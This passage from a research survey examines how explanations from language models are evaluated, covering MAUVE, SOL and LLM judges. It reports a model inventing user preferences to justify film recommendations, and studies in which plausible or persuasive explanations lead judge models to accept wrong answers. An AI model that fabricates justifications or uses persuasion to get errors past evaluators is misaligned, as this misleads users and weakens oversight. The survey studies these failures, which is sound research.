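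Another result limits what the validation can show about explanations. Pillutla and colleagues replaced the GPT-2 embeddings with GloVe, an older kind that gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. They averaged these over each text, which removed all information about word order. The worst-case correlations were 0.928 for human-like, 0.738 for interesting and 0.833 for sensible, all slightly higher than with GPT-2 embeddings. Word choice was therefore enough to predict these ratings. It wouldn't be enough to predict ratings of explanations, because swapping cause and effect can leave the words unchanged.

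*RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a separate project, offers some support. It trained a model to choose the continuation that best fits an opening passage. Averaged over four language models and two kinds of text, the best version of this model raised MAUVE from 77.3 with nucleus sampling to 85.0, on a scale of 100. English teachers and writers preferred the chosen continuations to nucleus samples in 74.5% of comparisons. The MAUVE scores therefore agreed with the readers' preferences, although one agreement of this kind is weak evidence. A crude rule that picked the continuation sharing the most words with the opening also raised MAUVE, to 79.7.

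These studies used continuations of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations. Pillutla and colleagues presented MAUVE as a metric for open-ended text and left tasks with a fixed set of correct references, such as translation, to future work. Explanations fall somewhere between the two, because there are many good ways to explain a label, but each has to justify that label for that item.

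### How the score depends on the number of texts

Cluster shares calculated from a limited number of texts are partly random, and MAUVE counts random differences as real ones. The following estimate of the effect is rough and does not come from the papers. Suppose two collections come from exactly the same source and each contributes about m texts to every cluster. At the equal mixture, both divergences are then about 1/(4m) instead of zero. This lowers the expected score from 1 to about 0.965 with ten texts per cluster, as in the standard setting, and to a little over 0.8 with four.

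Researchers have found values close to the first figure when comparing human text with human text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* reports 0.961 for two sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, and *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.970 for two sets of web pages. MAUVE's practical ceiling in the standard setting is therefore around 0.97 rather than 1.

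Using fewer clusters reduces the noise, but it also treats more texts as the same. For a close relative of MAUVE, with n texts in each collection, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected error grows no faster than

√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The first two terms come from sampling and rise with the number of clusters. The third comes from grouping different texts together and falls.

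This trade-off is a problem for explanations because people have to write the references. At ten texts per cluster, ExBAN's 250 explanations would form 25 clusters, probably too few to separate many kinds of reasons.

Kornhardt and colleagues measured how the MAUVE score depends on the number of texts and clusters, using up to 25,000 texts from one language model and between 50 and 2,500 clusters. When they kept the standard ratio of one cluster to ten texts, the score fell as they added texts and had not settled by 5,000 texts. When they compared human text with human text and kept the number of clusters fixed, the score rose towards 1. Neither the system nor the human source had changed, so scores from papers that use different numbers of texts or clusters are not comparable.

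MAUVE's rankings are more stable than its scores. In the 2021 experiments, varying the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 left the order of the text-generation settings almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.99 or more against the standard number of clusters. Adding half a text to each cluster count raised the score of Medium with ancestral sampling from 0.373 to 0.446 without changing any ranks. A developer can therefore compare systems if every score comes from the same number of texts, the same embedding model and the same version of the metric.

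Differences between MAUVE scores also need to exceed the variation between runs to be meaningful. Over five runs with new samples, the standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.002 to 0.018 across the eight GPT-2 settings. The best setting scored 0.003 higher than the next, which is less than the standard deviation of its own score, 0.004.

Text length also affects MAUVE. Its score falls as GPT-2's continuations get longer, which Pillutla and colleagues count in its favour because GPT-2 tends to drift off topic. MAUVE's agreement with raters also depends on how much of each text it covers. The raters had seen continuations of at most 256 tokens. Kornhardt and colleagues generated new texts for the same eight settings and calculated worst-case correlations at 256 and 1,024 tokens. MAUVE's correlation with ratings of how sensible the text was fell from 0.833 at 256 tokens to 0.762 at 1,024,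 while its correlation with ratings of how interesting the text was rose from 0.643 to 0.714.

### Why the last few words matter so much

MAUVE keeps only the embedding of a text's last token, so earlier tokens can affect the score only through that embedding. *On the Blind Spots* tests how well this works on Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. The researchers either replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones or shuffled them, at the start, middle or end of every paragraph, then compared the damaged paragraphs with intact ones. RoBERTa, the alternative to GPT-2 in the table, reads a text in both directions instead of only from left to right.

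| Damage to ten tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Random tokens, start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Random tokens, middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| Random tokens, end | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Shuffled, start | 0.916 | 0.342 |
| Shuffled, middle | 0.943 | 0.603 |
| Shuffled, end | 0.020 | 0.242 |

With GPT-2, ten tokens of nonsense at the start of every paragraph lowered the score by about 1%, while the same nonsense at the end lowered it by over 99%. The paper links this to GPT-2's internal weighting, which concentrates on the tokens just before the current one. It suggests that RoBERTa could be the better choice, and with RoBERTa the score does fall with nonsense in any position. But a score of 0.037 is also out of proportion to the damage, since about 96% of each paragraph is intact. Both versions also failed a test in which sentences were reordered.

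This problem should affect short explanations less than the longer ones that current models write, because even the first word of a dozen-word explanation is close to the end. If a long explanation gives its reason in the first sentence and ends by restating the answer, MAUVE with GPT-2 may mostly reflect the restatement.

Kornhardt and colleagues found that how texts end can affect the comparison of real systems. ELF-M and ELF-L, two sizes of a model that refines a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token, had MAUVE scores that differed by 0.168. When the researchers cut the last eight tokens from every machine and human text, the difference shrank to 0.024. The cut also reduced the share of ELF-L's texts that ended with a full stop from 54.1% to 2.7%.

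In another test, they compared two ways of sampling from a third model, DUO. The two methods scored 0.836 and 0.492. They then weighted the texts, without changing any words, so that each last token occurred as often as in human text. The scores became 0.843 and 0.591, which closed about a quarter of the gap, so most of the difference between the methods had some other cause.

Collections of explanations could easily differ in the same way. If annotators often leave out the final full stop and a system never does, MAUVE may fall for a reason no reader would care about. Stripping final punctuation from both collections before scoring would remove this difference, but not other differences in how the explanations end.

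### SOL, a proposed replacement

One remedy is to average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text. Kornhardt and colleagues tried this and found that MAUVE then falls too far when the text is only slightly damaged. Inserting a meaningless marker at 10% of word boundaries reduced the score from 0.97 to 0.06, so it can hardly distinguish mild damage from severe damage.

Their own metric, SOL (short for sliced optimal transport for language), keeps the embeddings of every token and does without clusters. It first projects the embeddings onto a random direction, which gives one number per token. It sorts these numbers within each text and takes a randomly weighted average of the sorted list, so that each text becomes a single number. With n texts in each collection, it then sorts the human values x and the machine values y and compares them in order, the smallest with the smallest and so on:

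d² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

SOL repeats this for 1,024 random directions combined with 1,024 sets of random weights, averages the results and takes the square root, with a fixed scaling factor. Identical collections score 0, and larger values mean the collections differ more.

The next table gives the worst-case correlations with the original GPT-2 ratings for 256-token texts. Dream is a recent language model that processes text in both directions.

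| Judgment | MAUVE, GPT-2 | SOL, GPT-2 | MAUVE, Dream | SOL, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.976 |
| Interesting | 0.643 | 0.762 | 0.690 | 0.857 |
| Sensible | 0.833 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.976 |

SOL does better than MAUVE in every row, and both metrics do better with the newer model's embeddings. But at 1,024 tokens with GPT-2 embeddings, SOL is better by only one or two of the smallest possible steps. With embeddings from a third model, OLMo, MAUVE did slightly better for interesting text at 256 tokens. The test reuses the eight settings and the ratings from 2021, so it adds no human judgments of newer systems.

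SOL is less sensitive than MAUVE to the number of texts, but it too depends on where errors occur in a text. With GPT-2 embeddings, shuffling some of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.224 to 0.340, while the same shuffling in the last 5% raised it only to 0.226. Each token's embedding depends on the tokens before it, so an early error affects all the later embeddings. MAUVE has the opposite bias. With Dream's embeddings, SOL responded about equally to shuffling at either end, which is one reason Kornhardt and colleagues recommend them.

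### Finding repetitive explanations

Comparing whole collections can detect a loss of variety that an average over single texts misses. In an experiment with SOL, Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced 3,000 web texts with copies of one text. Perplexity, which is an average over texts, improved from 14.1 to 8.9 even though the collection had lost all its variety, while SOL rose sharply. In MAUVE, the copies would all fall in one cluster, and the score would drop for the same reason as in the two-cluster example.

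A system that explains everything with one template is a milder case. BLEU's average doesn't show whether a thousand explanations share different words with their references or the same few words every time. MAUVE can detect the repetition if its clusters separate the template from other ways of explaining, but they may not. K-means groups texts with similar embeddings, and for explanations of everyday scenes, that similarity could reflect subject matter. Template explanations about dogs would then join human explanations about dogs, and each cluster would hold the same share of the system's explanations as of the human ones.

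A simpler check is to count repeated phrases. Distinct-4, one of the measures in the 2023 comparison, is the share of four-token sequences in a collection that are distinct. Human web text scored 0.878. Small GPT-2 scored 0.072 when it always chose the most likely next token, which makes it repeat itself. A developer could compare the score of a system's explanations with that of the annotators' explanations, and a difference would mean that one set repeats phrases more than the other. Since e-SNLI's annotators also reuse certain sentence forms, the target should be their level of repetition, not the lowest possible.

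MAUVE gives one score for a whole collection of explanations, so it can't identify which ones are responsible for a low score, rank two explanations of the same item, or filter out bad ones. It also can't be correlated with human ratings of individual explanations. A system-level correlation requires human ratings of many systems, because each system contributes only one data point.

### Better than human, but different

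MAUVE treats human text as the target, so any systematic departure from it lowers the score, even an improvement. In the two-cluster example, suppose the annotators all explain in one way, while a system explains half of the items that way and the other half in a better way that no annotator used. The system scores 0.28, the same as if half of its explanations were nonsense that fell in a cluster of their own.

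Kornhardt and colleagues observed a similar effect with SOL on news articles. Their reference collection was half world news and half sport. The distance increased when they removed the sport articles from the other collection, and also when they added articles about business and technology. The added articles were also written by people, but the reference collection had none on those topics.

A system scores higher on MAUVE if it reproduces the annotators' mistakes as often as they made them. This is a practical problem because raters have already preferred WT5-11B's explanations to those of e-SNLI's annotators. To imitate CoS-E faithfully, a system would even have to write some nonsense. The references should therefore be explanations that a developer would be happy for the system to write, which may mean selecting them by hand.

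### Explanations attached to the wrong questions

*MAUVE*, an online guide to the metric by Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, shows how to run the software. The user supplies one list of human texts and one list of machine texts and gets a number between 0 and 1. The software does not pair individual texts across the two lists.

Because MAUVE compares two unpaired collections, it cannot detect explanations attached to the wrong questions. Suppose someone shuffles the human explanations of a test set at random among the questions and submits them as a system's output. The track explanation might now accompany the guitar question, and nearly every explanation would be useless. But the collection contains the same texts as before, so the embeddings and clusters are the same, P equals Q, and MAUVE is exactly 1. BLEU would fall almost to zero. SOL also compares two unpaired collections, so it has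 the same limitation.

Embedding each explanation with its question and answer could restore some sensitivity, because a shuffled collection would then contain combinations that no annotator wrote. Pillutla and colleagues did something similar in their original experiments, where each text included the opening that the model had to continue. Kornhardt and colleagues removed the openings before scoring. Papers that report MAUVE for explanations would need to state whether they included the question and answer.

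Including the question may not be enough. If the question comes first, a wrong question changes only the start of the text, where GPT-2's last embedding was least sensitive to changes. If the question comes last, it contains the last token, and because both collections use the same questions, even bad explanations might score well.

Before relying on a MAUVE score, a developer can test whether it reflects how well explanations fit their questions. The developer can use one set of e-SNLI's human explanations as the reference and score a second set for the same items twice, once with each explanation paired with its own question and once with the explanations shuffled among the questions. If the two scores are nearly the same, that version of MAUVE is not measuring fit.

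## Comparisons with language models used as judges

An LLM judge can read the question, answer and explanation together, so it can assess whether the explanation belongs to the question, which MAUVE can't measure. Unlike a similarity score, it can also follow instructions about what to look for. LLM judges use this extra information, but not always well.

### What a judge reads

In the guitar example, a developer using reference-free judging could give a language model the premise, hypothesis, label and candidate explanation, and ask it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation justifies the label. In reference-based judging, the prompt also includes the annotator's explanation. Either prompt contains enough information to determine that "a man can be sleeping and playing guitar at the same time" contradicts the label and that "someone asleep cannot perform music" supports it, whereas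 BLEU gives the first explanation the higher score.

The prompt can also describe the reader. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, told their judges to imagine looking for a film on a Friday evening. The prompt included three films the user had recently watched, the recommended film and its explanation. The judges then rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", and gave a short reason for each rating.

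A judge can recognise a wrong answer that looks like a right one. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of language models on Greek school exams, reports a completely wrong mathematics answer with a BERTScore of 0.70, about the average for that exam. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave it 0. One answer doesn't show how often this happens, but BERTScore's narrow range can't explain the result, since an entirely wrong answer should score below average on any scale.

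### Agreement with people on each quality

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on each quality of a free-text explanation separately. Its 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions come from CoS-E, ECQA and other collections, from newly hired crowd workers, and from GPT-3.5. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite 500 of them to improve only fluency, so that good writing would be a less reliable sign of a good explanation.

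Five people rated each explanation on eight qualities, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers prompted language models to rate the same explanations without a reference. Most models did best when the prompt copied the human raters' guidelines word for word. The table shows Spearman correlations with the majority labels.

| Quality | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Mixtral 8x22B | Gemma 2 27B |
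|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Overall quality | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Well written | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Related to the question | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Factual | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| New information | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Contrasts the answers | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

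GPT-4o's correlation of 0.76 for overall quality in *ACORN* is about twice the highest correlation that any similarity metric reached with ExBAN's informativeness ratings (0.39). The two figures come from different datasets, and *ACORN* reports no BLEU or BERTScore results that would allow a direct comparison.

The mix of sources also makes *ACORN* an easier test. Average overall ratings range from 1.9 out of 5 for CoS-E to 4.3 for explanations from the new crowd workers, so a judge can raise its correlation by telling very bad collections from very good ones. Within a single source, the ratings have about 72% of the spread of the whole dataset. By the formula used earlier for a narrower range of quality, GPT-4o's correlation would fall from 0.76 to roughly 0.64. The mix of sources also explains the correlations for contrast. About 95% of explanations in three of the sources contrast the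 answers, and almost none in the others do, so recognising each source's style is nearly enough to predict the contrast ratings.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a language model judge could replace a human rater. When GPT-4o replaced one of five raters, chosen at random, average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose slightly, from 0.570 to 0.587. This suggests that GPT-4o's ratings differ from people's no more than people's ratings differ from each other. But when the researchers added a third vote to those of two people, the correlation with the original labels was 0.83 if the vote came from a model and 0.89 if it came from a person. This comparison favours the person, whose vote had helped decide the original label. The researchers recommend using judges for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

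Some later results are as good or better. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), language model judges rated written explanations of how parts of a neural network carry out a task. Their agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for the quality of the description and 0.86 for whether it identified the task correctly. People agreed less with each other on whether the proposed checks of an explanation were sound, and the paper advises against using judges to produce a main score for soundness.

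Judges and similarity metrics can also rank systems similarly. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored story narration from 32 system configurations with BERTScore and with the average of three judges, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.70. A developer choosing between very different systems might therefore make the same choice with either method. The comparison doesn't include human ratings, so it doesn't show whether that choice would be right.

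### Long explanations and lenient judges

Wardatzky and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to write 18 versions of the explanation for each of 989 film recommendations, varying the information it received about the user and the recommender system. Fourteen language models rated all the explanations, ranging from small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A group of 216 people rated 100 of the explanations, drawn from five of the 18 versions.

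Both people and the judges gave higher ratings to longer explanations. Word count correlated with people's ratings at 0.458 and with the judges' at 0.506. With 100 explanations, the 95% interval around 0.458 runs from about 0.29 to 0.60, so the study doesn't show that judges favour length more than people do. Both groups, and especially the judges, also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read. Reading ease correlated with people's ratings at −0.307 and with the judges' at −0.533, a wider gap than for length.

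Length may not have caused these ratings, because the shortest explanations, at about 28 words, also differed from the rest in content. The model that wrote them received only the path by which the recommender had reached the film, such as a genre it shared with a film the user had watched. These explanations had the lowest average ratings, 3.12 out of 5 from people and 2.61 from the judges. The other four versions that people rated averaged between 3.47 and 3.63 in both groups.

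Of the five versions, only the unpopular one was written with access to the path that led the system to recommend the film. The version people liked most came from a prompt that included neither the path nor the user's viewing history, so the model made up preferences for the user. The language-model judges ranked this version second. Neither the people nor the judges could see the path, and both preferred an invented reason to the real one. BLEU against a human reference would not have detected the invention either.

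Of the individual judges, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed most closely with human ratings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.409. Larger models generally did better than small ones. With a little randomness in their output, three judges repeated their ratings exactly in over 70% of cases, but MiniMax M2.5 did so in only 16%.

Language models used as judges can be too lenient even on criteria that sound objective. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had GPT-5-mini explain eight software bugs three times each. Twelve people with a software background marked each of the 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria, with a short description of the bug's actual cause to help them. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then judged the same explanations, and the table shows the average for the three models.

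| Criterion | People passed | Judges passed | Judges agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

The figures don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time, which is higher than the real judges' average in each case. The published vote shares also imply that every one of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half of the people on each of these three criteria. The sample therefore can't show whether the judges would catch an explanation that most people would fail on those criteria.

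The same study has better evidence that the judges' ratings are somewhat informative. The researchers scored thousands of explanations on six criteria, using a judge for four of them, and then had the model fix each bug with the explanation in its prompt. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had three kinds of debugging information, 89% of its fixes worked with explanations scored in the top quarter, 34% with those in the bottom quarter, and 50% with no explanation. Part of this difference may arise because some bugs are easier both to explain and to fix. Each model also judged its own explanations, so the result may not hold when a model judges another model's explanations.

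### When the judge has no reference

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, compared judges with conventional metrics on software tasks. In one task, models translated code into another programming language. In another, they summarised in English what code does, which is closer to a free-text explanation. Two people rated 150 outputs for each task. The table shows Spearman correlations with their average rating.

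| Score | Code translation | Code summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| METEOR | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 as judge | 0.62 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o was far better than any metric on translated code. On summaries, ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings was about twice GPT-4o's, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance with 150 texts. BLEU and BERTScore did no better than GPT-4o, so the result favours only some similarity metrics. No method did well on the summaries compared with the two human raters, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.74.

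Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the models explained the code step by step when they should have summarised its purpose, and that the judges failed to mark this down. The extra words would lower a ROUGE-L score by reducing precision. The comparison was also uneven, because the human raters and the metrics had a reference summary, while the judges had only the code, the summary being scored and the criteria. The missing reference can't fully account for the judges' results, because GPT-4o did well on translation without one. A reference may matter more for summaries, where it shows how much detail people expected.

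*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what a reference adds by removing it. Thirty-six people with writing expertise scored machine-written fiction, essays, reports and contracts, and the researchers checked how often GPT-5.2 chose the same text from a pair as they did. Because the study used these kinds of text, its evidence on explanations is indirect.

| Task | Full prompt | No scoring guide | No reference |
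|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Write from an instruction | 92% | 72% | 56% |

Without a reference, the judge's choices in the last row were little better than guessing. All the percentages are even, which would fit 50 pairs per task. Each figure is therefore uncertain by several points, but the drop from 92% to 56% is much too large to be noise.

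Other experiments found smaller gains. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 72.3% across 11 judges given a standard prompt without a reference. Three prompts that included a reference raised the average to between 74.0% and 77.7%, and a fourth raised it further. The paper's best prompt also increased agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. The gain from a reference therefore depends on how the prompt tells the judge to use it.

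A language model judge that is given a reference doesn't necessarily reward similar wording. The judge that Nagl and colleagues used for law exams graded solutions that overlapped heavily with the reference more harshly than people did. A bad reference could still mislead a judge. The references in *RAVEL* are mostly professional writing, unlike those in CoS-E.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

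An explanation can also make a judge worse at recognising a wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with 14 models that read images and text. The main test has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question once, getting 96 wrong and 84 right.

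The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. They chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers then added an explanation that supported the answer and changed nothing else, so any change in the verdicts came from the explanation. The table shows the effect of an ordinary justification for seven of the judges and the average across all 14.

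| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: alone | With explanation | Correct answers rejected: alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
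| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 30.2% | 33.3% | 17.9% |
| Average of 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

On average, the justification reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. The reduction was 13.8 points for the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer. Arguments written to persuade, using 41 different techniques, were no more effective and reduced rejection by 12.5 points.

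The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just readier to accept, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If W is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and C the share of correct answers it rejects,

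d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates in the table, d′ hardly changes (0.54 to 0.61), while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' own averages over the judges show the same pattern. The explanations mostly lowered the judges' standard for accepting an answer.

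In a further condition, generic text with no bearing on the question made the judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation wasn't the cause. In another, reasoning taken from a different question made all 14 much stricter, and their rejection rate for correct answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. These judges can detect when an explanation belongs to another question, which MAUVE can't, but they have more trouble detecting one that fits the question and is wrong about the image.

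Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. In the main test, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, but explanations misled GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate set of questions.

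Telling the judge to decide conservatively or having it answer the question first helped on average, but the effect depended on the model. The conservative instruction raised the rate at which Gemma 3-12B rejected wrong answers by 22.7 points, but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B. A reference might also help, and may have done so in the medical experiment with reversed evidence, where the published conclusion was available for comparison.

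### The faults that judges repair and the ones they share

Reference-free judges fix some weaknesses in BLEU and BERTScore. A reference-free judge isn't given an annotator's explanation, so it can't penalise a correct explanation for being worded differently. It can also check whether an explanation fits its question and which answer the explanation supports. *ACORN* shows that the 2024 models were good at identifying the supported answer.

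Faithfulness is different, because the text doesn't show a judge how the system reached its answer either. A judge asked to rate faithfulness will still give a score. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME, which list the inputs that most influenced a prediction. These aren't free-text explanations, but researchers can check them by removing the listed inputs and measuring how much the prediction changes.

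GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.693. Its faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the removal test, with a slight correlation in the wrong direction (−0.127). The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in those ratings. The prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the method's reputation.

Judges can also interpret a vaguer criterion differently. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* used three judges to rate the trustworthiness of models' explanations of their own answers. Ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, but Gemma 3 27B's ratings were unrelated to either set. None of the three judges' ratings correlated significantly with those of the human participants. The highest correlation with human ratings was 0.51, and its p-value implies only about a dozen data points, too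 few to rule out a moderate correlation.

A language model is more useful for testing faithfulness when it predicts the system's behaviour than when it judges the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model as a predictor in this way.

Judges therefore can't tell how an answer was produced any better than similarity scores can, and they are also lenient and tend to accept plausible errors. The severity of these faults varies by model. The same kind of justification made InternVL3.5-8B accept far more wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly fewer, so neither result predicts how a newer judge will behave. A developer can test a new judge by giving it explanations of answers already known to be right or wrong, then counting separately how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The test set needs plenty of bad explanations, or a judge that accepts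 everything will look reliable.
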